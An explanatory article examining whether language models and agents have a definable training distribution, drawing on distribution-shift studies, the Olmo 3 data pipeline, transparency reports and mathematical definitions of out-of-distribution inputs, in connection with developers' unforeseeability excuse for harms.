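# Whether general-purpose language models and agents have a definable training distribution

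## What is a training distribution, and what excuse is built on it?

A machine learning model's training distribution is the probability distribution assumed to have produced the data the model learned from. The training data are a finite set of items, such as images or texts, but the same distribution could have produced other items of the same sort. The idea comes from statistics and suits systems with a single job. Developers now also build general-purpose models, which can perform many distinct tasks and have no single fixed use, and agents, which are models that act over many steps through tools. Researchers disagree about whether such systems have a definable training distribution.

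The disagreement affects whether a developer is to blame when its model fails and someone is harmed. The developer may say that nobody could have foreseen the failure because the input was unlike anything in training. This unforeseeability excuse depends on a line between inputs inside the training distribution and inputs outside it. It makes most sense for narrow systems, where such a line often exists.

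### Supervised learning and the held-out test

In supervised learning a developer collects pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct answer, or label, and adjusts a function $f$ until $f(x)$ agrees with $y$ on most of them. A loss function $L$ scores each answer. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. The average over the items at hand is the empirical risk. The developer would rather know the true risk, which Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define as the expected loss over the whole distribution:

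$$R_{true}(f) = \mathbb{E}[L(f(X), Y)]$$

Nobody can compute this quantity, because nobody knows the distribution. The link between the quantity and the data is the assumption that all items, in training and in later use, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is drawn separately from the same distribution.

Even under this assumption, error on the training items is a poor guide, since the developer chose $f$ for doing well on exactly those items. The remedy is to withhold some items from training and measure error on them afterwards. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains why this works. By the time of the test the classifier is fixed and does not depend on the test items, so measuring its error is just a matter of estimating a mean. Hoeffding's inequality, as given in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), limits how far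 such an estimate can stray. Let $r$ be the true error rate of the classifier and $\hat{r}$ the rate measured on $n$ independent held-out items. Then for any margin $t$ above zero,

$$P(|\hat{r} - r| \geq t) \leq 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

With 20,000 held-out items, the chance that the measured error rate is off by one percentage point or more is at most about 3.7%, and for two points or more it is below one in four million. The bound holds for any classifier, however complex, but only for new items from the same source. It also covers only the overall error rate, so a developer can know that 3% of answers will be wrong without knowing which ones.

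### A classifier at a new hospital

The standard example of what happens when the source of the data changes comes from hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, includes an adapted collection of 455,954 small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, each labelled by whether its centre contains tumour. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 302,436 patches from three of the hospitals. It correctly classified 96.6% of other patches from those three hospitals, but only 78.7% of patches from one of the remaining hospitals and 67.3% from the other. A likely cause is that laboratories stain and scan their slides differently. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes this variability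 as known to erode performance.

The 29-point drop is only a rough measure of the effect of changing hospitals. The home accuracy of 96.6% is inflated because Vadlamani and colleagues also used those patches to choose which version of the network to keep. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that the patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the network was tested on new pieces of familiar slides, which is easier than being tested on new patients. A new hospital's slides might also be harder for any classifier, including one trained there. Koh and colleagues raise this problem, but their comparison for the tissue data (93.2% at home, 70.3% at a new hospital) does not control for it. Their results also varied between repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the new hospital. A large gap is still likely after accounting for these problems.

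Sometimes the problem is already in the training data, and the held-out test cannot reveal it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A model trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network can learn that shortcut, since a separate network identified the hospital system from the image in more than 99.9% of cases for both.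 The shortcut works just as well on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals, so using it raises the test score.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution, the distribution of inputs a released model receives. Textbooks classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution $P(x, y)$ changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes but the distribution of answers for a given input, $P(y|x)$, does not. A new stain is roughly a covariate shift, since it changes how a tumour looks without making it benign. Under label shift, the frequency of the answers, $P(y)$, changes but each class looks the same as before. The gap in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and the NIH is partly a label shift. Under concept shift, $P(y|x)$ itself changes. Tamang and colleagues also count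 the arrival of new classes as concept shift, as when a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is given an image of a fox.

Koh and colleagues cut the matter another way. They treat the data as a mixture of domains (hospitals, countries, groups of users), each with its own distribution $P_d$, so that the training distribution is a weighted sum:

$$P^{train} = \sum_d q_d^{train} P_d$$

In domain generalization, the model is tested on domains that had no weight in training, like the fourth and fifth hospitals. In subpopulation shift, every domain was present in training and only the weights change. Subpopulation shift can do as much damage. A classifier of toxic online comments in the benchmark was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate on its worst group, even though its training data included every group.

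An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would never, or hardly ever, produce it. "Hardly ever" leaves the threshold open to dispute, and Koh and colleagues concede that a domain that appears very rarely in training fits neither of their categories cleanly. Tamang and colleagues apply the term to a whole test set whose distribution differs from that of training, but a developer who uses the excuse must show that the specific input that caused the harm was OOD. Evidence of a shift between populations does not show this. The tissue classifier still classified two in three patches correctly at the worse of the two new hospitals, and it may have made some of its mistakes there even on patches from the hospitals it was trained on.

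Not every shift leads to failure. Koh and colleagues chose their datasets because accuracy fell on them, but they also list several real shifts where accuracy did not fall appreciably, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new places.

### Training distribution, deployment distribution, intended domain

People who discuss such failures often confuse the training distribution, the deployment distribution and the intended domain. The training distribution is a statistical assumption about where the training data came from. The deployment distribution is a fact about the inputs customers actually give the system, and it changes when the customers change. The intended domain is the maker's decision about what the system is for, which is expressed in manuals, contracts and advertising and can be stated without probabilities.

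Suppose a company trains the tissue classifier at three hospitals and sells it for "lymph-node slides from any hospital". A slide from a fourth hospital is outside the training distribution, but it is within the intended domain from the start and enters the deployment distribution once that hospital buys the product. If a veterinary clinic feeds in slides from dogs, those slides enter the deployment distribution too, but the company never meant the product for them. Koh and colleagues note that developers of medical models commonly train on patients from a few hospitals and then deploy the model more broadly. So the fact that an input was outside the training distribution does not imply that the customer used the product in an unintended way, and only the second clearly moves the blame to the customer.

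### Foreseeability and the responsibility gap

Fault ordinarily presupposes that the person at fault could have seen the harm coming. A comparison of contract, tort and criminal law by Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, finds foreseeability among the conditions of every type of legal liability. They include strict liability, which requires no fault, on the ground that a person must at least have been able to recognise and control the source of danger. The prevalent standard for negligence is objective. It asks what a reasonably prudent person in the defendant's position would have done, so a developer cannot escape simply by having failed to think. In the United States the test often takes the form of the Hand formula, on which conduct is negligent if

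$$P \times L > B$$

where $P$ is the probability of the harm, $L$ its size and $B$ the burden of preventing it. For the tissue classifier, $B$ would include the cost of having a pathologist label some slides from each new hospital and running the test again there.

Whether a neural network's failure counts as foreseeable depends on how specific the prediction must be. Nobody can say in advance which inputs a network will get wrong. It is much easier to predict that accuracy may fall at a new hospital, and Erdélyi and Erdélyi say that for strict-liability torts it is enough to foresee the type of harm. They nevertheless conclude that some neural networks fail the legal test altogether. In one of their examples, researchers trained a classifier on ten pictures of wolves, all with snow in the background, and ten of huskies, all without. The classifier relied on the snow to tell them apart. This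 is weak support for their conclusion, because the researchers had planted the snow and knew what to expect. Erdélyi and Erdélyi also leave the case law of particular countries to later work, so their argument is about legal concepts, not what courts have decided.

An older, philosophical form of the worry appears in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argues that learning machines cause harms for which no human can fairly be held responsible. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine sets out what it will do in normal use, which passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the results unless the machine departs from its specification, in which case the manufacturer is.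 This division fails for a learning machine, because its behaviour comes from experience that neither party chose. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting elevator that strands an executive for half an hour and makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the elevator had altered its own parameters to suit the building's traffic. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

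Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after they are sold, and much of the paper is about them. The tissue classifier's parameters, however, stay fixed after training, and its developer can test it for as long as they are willing and can afford to. Matthias does discuss a medical classifier, one that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. He clears its programmer because the machine's limits are "clearly known beforehand" and society accepts them for the sake of the benefits, which is nearly the opposite of arguing that its errors were unforeseeable. In a footnote, he also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly warning of its dangers.

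### The excuse in premises

The unforeseeability excuse does not need a machine that keeps learning. It puts an unfamiliar input where Matthias has a changing machine, and it runs as follows:

1. Every input lies either inside or outside the training distribution, and someone can tell which.
2. Held-out testing allows a developer to foresee failures on inputs inside the training distribution, and only on those.
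3. The developer had no other reasonable way to foresee failures on inputs outside it.
4. The input that led to the harm lay outside it.
5. Nobody is at fault for a failure that they could not reasonably have foreseen.
6. Therefore the developer is not at fault for this failure.

For the tissue classifier, the first premise is close to true. Each patch comes with a record of its hospital, and the developer can name the three hospitals that supplied the training data, so a slide from anywhere else counts as outside the distribution. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, the difference between hospitals was plain even in the pixels. Hospital of origin is only a rough criterion, since some slides from a fourth hospital may look just like slides from the first, but both sides in a dispute could check the record.

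Hoeffding's inequality supports the second premise if foreseeing a rate of failure counts as foreseeing failures. Matthias would deny that it does, because he argues that a statistical fact doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible for them. But if he is right, the training distribution is irrelevant to the argument, because a developer can't foresee particular errors either inside or outside it. Anyone who uses the excuse therefore has to accept that foreseeing a rate is enough.

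The third premise also has some merit, because the size of a drop in performance is very hard to know without labelled examples from the new place. The developer could not have calculated from the first three hospitals' data that accuracy would be 78.7% at one new hospital and 67.3% at another. In the X-ray study, models trained on a single hospital system did significantly worse at the other large system but showed no significant drop in Indiana.

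A developer who sells to any hospital today but tests at only three can hardly call the possibility of a drop in performance unforeseeable, however. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that clinicians might trust such systems too much, and *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* cites a series of studies that found poor performance under shift and recommends test data from a different source. The excuse is stronger when the manual restricts the product to the three hospitals and a buyer ignores the restriction, though it then depends partly on the manual.

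All of this reasoning relies on the first premise, the one that general-purpose models put in doubt. For the tissue classifier, a list of hospitals separates what is inside the training distribution from what is outside it. It is far from clear what could replace that list for a model trained on text from much of the web and offered for almost any task.

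## Can the training distribution of a language model be written down?

The developer of a language model collects text from across the web, throws most of it away, repeats some of the rest and adds text that other models generated.

For a model made this way, "the training distribution" could mean the list of items the developer trained it on, the recipe the developer used to select and weight them, or the wider population they represent, such as all English text or all the questions people might ask a chatbot. A developer can keep the list and the recipe as files, but the population would have to exist independently of anything the developer did.

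Few developers publish enough for outsiders to tell these apart. One exception is the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which released its Olmo 3 models along with their data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute made the models, which come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

### Collecting and filtering the text

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The text needs no labels, because the next token is the right answer. Most of Olmo 3's pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of web pages. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents, all from 2024 or earlier. They used simple rules to remove pages from blocklisted sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols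 or repeated phrases, and pages in languages other than English. This left 38.8 billion documents, about two thirds of which were exact copies of others. After the team removed these, along with near-copies and repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents remained, less than 4% of the original number.

Removing duplicates makes training more efficient, but the collection no longer reflects how common a text is on the web. An article that appears on a thousand sites counts once. If the copies differ slightly, the team keeps the one that Common Crawl visited last.

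The team gathered academic PDFs with its own crawler, which started from academic sites and paper repositories, followed site owners' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. The crawler found 238 million documents. The team then used Google's Gemma 3 models to flag personal information in the opening of each remaining document, and wrote rules for which flagged documents to drop. After further filtering, 108 million documents were left.

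The team also sorted the web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers of quality, using scores from a small classifier. The classifier was trained with collections of instructions, chatbot conversations and answers to questions as examples of good text, and a sample of web pages as examples of bad text. Its scores therefore roughly measure how much a page resembles the exchanges one would want from a chatbot. This is a sensible criterion for a chatbot's developer, but the scores show little about what is typical of the web.

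### Choosing the mixture

At this point the team had a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and wanted a training mix of about 6 trillion, called Dolma 3 Mix. The last column below shows each source's tokens in the mix divided by its tokens in the pool. This ratio is an average, because the team dropped some documents from a source and repeated others.

| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mix | Share of mix | Mix ÷ pool |
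|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 2.99 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.46 |
| Papers with LaTeX notation | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.37 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

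The mix has the form that Koh and colleagues gave to training distributions, a weighted sum over domains. To find good weights, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different random mixture, and tested them on a suite of benchmark tasks. For each task $j$ they fitted a function $\hat{g}_j(w)$ that predicts a model's loss on the task from the vector of mixture weights $w$. They then looked for the weights with the lowest average predicted loss over the $m$ tasks:

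$$\min_w \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat{g}_j(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i T \leq k N_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of domain $i$, $T$ is the total number of tokens wanted, and $N_i$ is the number available from that domain. The constraint stops the search from repeating any domain more than $k$ times, with $k$ between 4 and 7. The team ran this search in several rounds because new data kept arriving. They ran the first round on an older web collection, expecting the preferences to carry over.

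The search favoured science, mathematics and software among web topics, and Python over Java among programming languages. In a trial with larger models, the new web mixture improved the average loss but worsened results on 13 of 54 tasks. The search returned different mixtures when the team swapped in benchmarks that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding, so the weights depend on which tests the developer cares about. Ettinger and colleagues contrast their mixture with the "natural distribution", by which they mean the proportions in their own pool after filtering.

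Within each web topic, the team then discarded the worst pages and repeated the best. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include each page in the top 5% seven times.

### Mid-training

Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a much smaller and more selective set. The institute's previous models also had this stage, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that it substantially improved them on many benchmarks. Olmo 3's mid-training set, Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, has 100 billion tokens. The sources that Ettinger and colleagues mark as synthetic add up to about 58% of it. Much of the synthetic material is existing text rewritten by a language model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions.

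Some of the training data has a very specific purpose. MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, comes with 7,500 separate problems for training. The team generated 100 similar problems, with solutions, for each of these, and a trial run on the resulting data raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. The team tested most candidate datasets this way, training briefly on a blend of the candidate and ordinary web text and comparing the result with a baseline. They considered 25 sources for mathematics and kept five.

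Mid-training supplied less than 2% of the tokens that the 7-billion-parameter model saw in its base training, yet the model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during the stage. The choice of data can make a difference this large. In two trial runs of 100 billion tokens each, a model trained on a mix heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics, while one trained on a mix without them scored 27.5. A single table of proportions for all of training would therefore be misleading, because a small dataset can matter a great deal if it comes late. The recipe describes a sequence of distributions, which the developers took into account by keeping some ordinary web pages in the mid-training set to avoid moving too far from the pretraining distribution.

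To keep test scores valid, the team also searched the mid-training data for benchmark items and deleted those they found, including more than 60,000 training examples for DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The deletion was incomplete. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports many reworded duplicates of test items in Olmo 3's data. A final stage of base training, on 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on the model's size, taught the models to handle long documents. About a third of that text was long PDFs, some with synthetic exercises inserted, and the rest came from the mid-training mix.

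### Fine-tuning, preferences and reinforcement

After base training, the model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. The Olmo team used a group of datasets called Dolci to turn it into several products, including Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to prompts. The set for the smaller Think model has 2.27 million examples. A third of them come from one collection of mathematics problems, which repeats the same problem up to 16 times with different solutions. Only 3.7% come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. Other companies' models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the answers. The team filtered out examples with, among other things, incorrect code, mentions of other AI developers and signs of Chinese political values. It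 also removed or reduced the number of requests that did not suit the model, such as requests for pictures.

Preference training uses pairs of answers and teaches the model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For Olmo 3 Think, the team took 200,000 prompts and had a large model, Qwen 3 32B, write the preferred answers and a tiny model from the same family write the rejected ones. A development model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks rose to 72.9 after preference training, but fell to 64.5 when it was instead trained further to imitate only the preferred answers.

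This doesn't fit well with the idea that a model learns from a sample of some distribution. The tiny model's bad answers are as much a part of the training data as anything else, but the model learned to avoid them. Even when an input closely matches a training item, we still need to know what the model learned to do with it.

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies only prompts and a way of scoring answers. Olmo 3 Think had about 105,000 prompts in this stage. The model wrote several answers to each, and a program checked the mathematics, ran the code or tested whether the answer followed the instructions. For general conversation, another language model gave the score. The answers are also training data, but the model writes them during training, and they change as it changes. When a model acts through tools, its own actions produce even more of the data. The choice of prompts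 also depended on the model. The team had the smaller model try each prompt eight times beforehand and dropped those it solved in more than 62.5% of attempts.

### What the list and the recipe can settle

Despite this complexity, a developer can record the list. The complications are problems of bookkeeping, and they arise even for Olmo 3. The smaller model trained on the whole pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, while the team stopped the larger one at 5.5 trillion, so one published mix corresponds to two different lists. Ettinger and colleagues also note that the mixes they released are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, though they contain every token used. During reinforcement learning, a developer also has to log the model's answers as it produces them.

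The list defines a perfectly good probability distribution, in which the probability of an item $x$ is its share of the $n$ items:

$$\hat{P}(x) = \frac{\text{number of times } x \text{ occurs}}{n}$$

But it gives probability zero to any text that is not on the list word for word, including a training document with one name changed. A developer who relied on this reading for the unforeseeability excuse would have to call nearly every customer prompt unforeseeable, even though the product is meant to answer new prompts.

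The recipe is more useful because parts of it can be applied to new material. The Olmo team's code could determine whether a web page from 2025 would pass the filters, which topic and tier it would fall into, and how often pages of that kind were repeated. The synthetic data are harder to reproduce, since GPT-4.1 would generate different text if given the same instructions again, but the instructions can be recorded. A long report and several code repositories together already describe Olmo 3's training distribution in this sense.

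With this recipe, a developer could run the kind of held-out test that supports the excuse for narrow systems. The developer would withhold random documents from the pretraining mix and measure how often the model's first guess at the next token is wrong in each document. Hoeffding's inequality would then bound the difference between the measured average and the true one. However, the result would apply only to predicting text from Dolma 3 Mix. Customers don't send inputs drawn from that mix, and a low error rate on it does not show how often the finished assistant will give harmful medical advice.

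### Why there is no population to recover

A bound for the assistant would require its training data to be a sample from a broader population. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that learning theory starts with the population and then considers a sample from it. Survey statisticians link the two with a sampling frame, a list or procedure that covers the members of the population and gives each a known chance of selection.

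Language model developers begin with the text they can collect and shape it until the model does well, and it is hard to name a population that the result represents. "English web pages" is a poor candidate because nobody has a list of all web pages, and the Olmo team kept fewer than one in 25 of the documents it started with, using rules that favour some kinds over others. "Good English text" is no better, because the classifier's scores define what counts as good, so the population would be whatever the developer selected.

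"What users ask" doesn't describe the training data well either, although it is closest to what the product is for. Most of the pretraining text isn't questions from users, and the Olmo team edited even the real conversations. In an intermediate set of 57,819 chat examples for reinforcement learning, they found 1,284 appearances of a character called Natsuki and 1,243 of one called Monika, because many WildChat users had been role-playing. They cut each character to at most ten examples, which was probably good for the model but moved the data away from what those users had asked.

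A statistician whose survey includes too many pensioners can reweight the results to the country's known age structure. Dolma 3 Mix cannot be corrected this way, because there is no true ratio of Python to Java, or of chemistry to football, to match. Different benchmarks led the Olmo team to different mixtures, and for the same reason none of these mixtures was biased.

Defining the population as everything the recipe could have produced gives a definite answer, but it relies on the recipe again, and the bound would still apply only to text that the recipe might select. The three hospitals behind the tissue classifier were not a random sample of hospitals, but "slides from these three hospitals" is still a definite population, even if it is narrower than the one the seller would like. Each hospital produces a definite stream of slides, and someone with access to its records could draw a random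 sample from them.

A developer could choose a population and sample from it properly, for instance by drawing at random from the prompts sent to its product in a given month. This would be a good way to build a test, but the sample would describe the deployment distribution during that month. The text the model had already learned from would still not be a random sample from a defined population.

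### What closed developers disclose

Most leading models come from companies that publish far less than the Allen Institute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall overstates how much individual companies changed, because the 2025 edition added indicators, including some on how companies acquire data, and assessed several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

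Training data is among the topics companies disclose least about. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies tended to score poorly on both data acquisition and data properties in 2025, as they had on data in the two earlier editions. Bommasani (2025), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that most or all developers were opaque about the copyright status of their data, access to it and the labour that went into it. Some companies are slow to publish even general documentation. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship and that Google published its documents for Gemini 2.5 well after releasing the model.

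The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary is meant to be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, so a provider can comply without releasing its list of training items or its mixture weights.

Closed developers could disclose much more. They wrote the recipes, can log what their training runs use, and could show both to an auditor or a court without publishing them. Disclosure would make the list and the recipe available for other models, as it has for Olmo 3, but it would not reveal a population, because the developers don't have one. A company that says a harmful input lay outside its training distribution can therefore only mean that the input was absent from its list or unlikely under its recipe. Nobody else can check that claim while the company keeps the list and the recipe secret.

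## Is there a precise definition of "outside the distribution" for open-ended text?

A company that calls a harmful prompt out-of-distribution needs a rule for deciding which prompts are inside the distribution. Researchers have proposed several mathematical rules, mostly for images or small artificial languages. Some of them classify every prompt to a language model as inside the distribution, and others classify nearly every prompt as outside. The more sensible rules depend on a choice that the training data do not determine.

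### Counting strings

The list of training items is no use as a boundary, because nearly every customer prompt is missing from it. Some arithmetic shows how small a share of possible prompts any such list can hold. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The number of different strings of 20 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence, is

$$(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$$

If there are $10^{100}$ possible strings of a given length, a corpus of $10^{13}$ tokens contains at most about $10^{13}$ of them, or one in $10^{87}$, because only one string of that length can start at each token.

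Most of the $10^{100}$ strings are gibberish that nobody would type, so the comparison is exaggerated. But even if a writer has only ten sensible choices for each token, there are $10^{20}$ sensible strings of 20 tokens, which is ten million times as many as the corpus can hold, and $10^{40}$ of 40 tokens. People repeat stock phrases, and many short prompts occur in the training data word for word, but almost every long prompt is a new string.

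A prompt may be of a familiar kind even if its exact wording is new. A tenant who asks a chatbot for a polite letter about a broken boiler, giving the landlord's name and the date the boiler failed, has probably typed a prompt nobody has typed before. But the model has learned from many letters of complaint, so a useful definition should count the prompt as inside the distribution.

### Zero probability

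The strictest definition puts an input outside if the training distribution could never produce it:

$$P(x) = 0$$

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, apply this definition to a toy language with two rules. A legal string, such as "ab" or "aaabbb", must have equal numbers of a's and b's, and no "a" may follow a "b". The prompt "aab" is inside the distribution because adding one more "b" makes it legal. The prompt "abaa" is outside because no continuation can make it legal. Anyone who knows the two rules will sort prompts the same way.

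Web text has no such rules. It includes typos, computer logs, invented languages and pages of random characters, so it is hard to name a prompt that could never have appeared on the web.

A developer might instead use the probabilities that the trained model itself assigns to text. A language model assigns a probability $q$ to a string by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

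$$q(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

To get these probabilities, the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores with the softmax function:

$$q(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A language model computes token probabilities with exponentials, which are always positive, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every string. If "outside the distribution" means having zero probability, no text is outside. Images raise the same problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that adding even the slightest random noise to a set of images makes its density positive everywhere, so no possible image has zero density.

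### Low probability

The obvious repair is to replace zero with a threshold $\lambda$ and put an input outside if

$$p(x) \leq \lambda$$

A developer can choose $\lambda$ so that, say, 95% of draws from the training distribution fall inside. The other 5% then count as outside even though they also came from the training distribution.

A threshold on the probability of a whole string mostly separates short strings from long ones. If a model gives each token of an ordinary paragraph a probability of one in ten, a paragraph of 100 tokens has a probability of $10^{-100}$. Ten tokens picked at random, each with a probability of one in 100,000, have a probability of $10^{-50}$. A threshold between these two values would place the random tokens inside the distribution and the ordinary paragraph outside it. Averaging over tokens removes this problem, but a more serious one remains, which researchers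 first noticed in images.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood the model assigned to new images, in bits per dimension, where a lower number means more likely. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, while photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from the training data, averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the model rated the house numbers more likely by an average of about 3,300 bits per image. A likelihood threshold strict enough to reject the house numbers would have rejected the CIFAR-10 photographs first.

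Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with another pair of datasets. A model trained on pictures of clothing assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to new pictures of clothing (1.833 against 2.958, where lower means more likely). The pattern also appeared in two kinds of model besides Glow, including PixelCNN, which is autoregressive like a language model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. The researchers traced the effect in Glow partly to how much the images vary, which has little to do with whether the subject is familiar.

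Part of the difficulty is that the most probable outcome can itself be strange. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. A typicality test allows for this by flagging inputs that are either too improbable or too probable. For a single input, it asks whether

$$|-\log p(x) - H| > \epsilon$$

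where $H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the distribution and $\epsilon$ is a chosen margin.

Le Lan and Dinh show that neither test is safe even for a developer who knows the true distribution exactly. For continuous data, $p(x)$ is a density, an amount of probability per unit of length or volume, and it changes when someone describes the same objects in different units. If an invertible function $f$ re-encodes the data, then

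$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, and we call a square an outlier if its probability density is below 0.6. If we describe each square by its side, every density is 1, so there are no outliers. But if we describe the same squares by area, a square of side $x$ has a density of $1/(2x)$, which is 5 for a side of 0.1 and about 0.56 for a side of 0.9. Every square with a side above 0.83 metres is then an outlier.

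Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Under mild conditions, for any continuous positive score that stays above some minimum, some re-encoding makes each point's density equal to its score. They also show that a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Most of these re-encodings are artificial, but the usual way of storing an image, as a grid of brightness values, is also one choice among many.

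The proof does not carry over directly to text, because a string has a probability rather than a density, and renaming its tokens does not change that probability. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a similar problem remains, because an input's probability depends on which strings one counts as the same input. One exact wording of a question about a child's dose of ibuprofen might have a probability of $10^{-30}$, while all questions about children's doses of painkillers together might have a probability of one in a million.

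Another fix is to divide an input's density under the training distribution by its density under a background distribution, and to class the input as outside the training distribution if the ratio is low. Re-encoding changes both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But to choose the background distribution, the developer has to guess what outlying inputs look like. For a product open to the public, that means guessing what users will type.

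### Outside the convex hull

A geometric definition avoids probabilities. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A point $x$ is in the hull of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ if it is a weighted average of them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i x_i, \qquad a_i \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i = 1$$

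Under this definition, a model interpolates when an input lies in the hull and extrapolates otherwise. Many people expect models to do worse when they extrapolate. The definition matches common sense when each item has one or two measurements. For example, a model that predicts weight from height, fitted to people between 150 and 190 centimetres tall, extrapolates for someone who is 210 centimetres tall.

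It breaks down when each item has many measurements. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point from the same ball almost certainly falls outside the hull of $N$ earlier points if

$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and almost certainly inside if $N$ is larger. The theorem describes a limit and real data do not fill a ball evenly, so it gives only rough numbers. With 100 dimensions the threshold is about $10^{13}$ points. With 1,000, it is about $3 \times 10^{147}$.

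Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. They took the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes for each picture, chose 10, 20 or 30 of them at random, and checked how many test images lay in the hull of the training images.

| Numbers used per image | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR (small photographs) | ImageNet (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
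| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

These are ordinary held-out images from the same collections as the training images, so any sensible definition should put most of them inside the distribution. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models are almost always extrapolating, and that being outside the hull is little help in predicting failure because the models often do very well there. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes in an appendix that, with data of high intrinsic dimension, a model has to extrapolate even if the distribution never changes.

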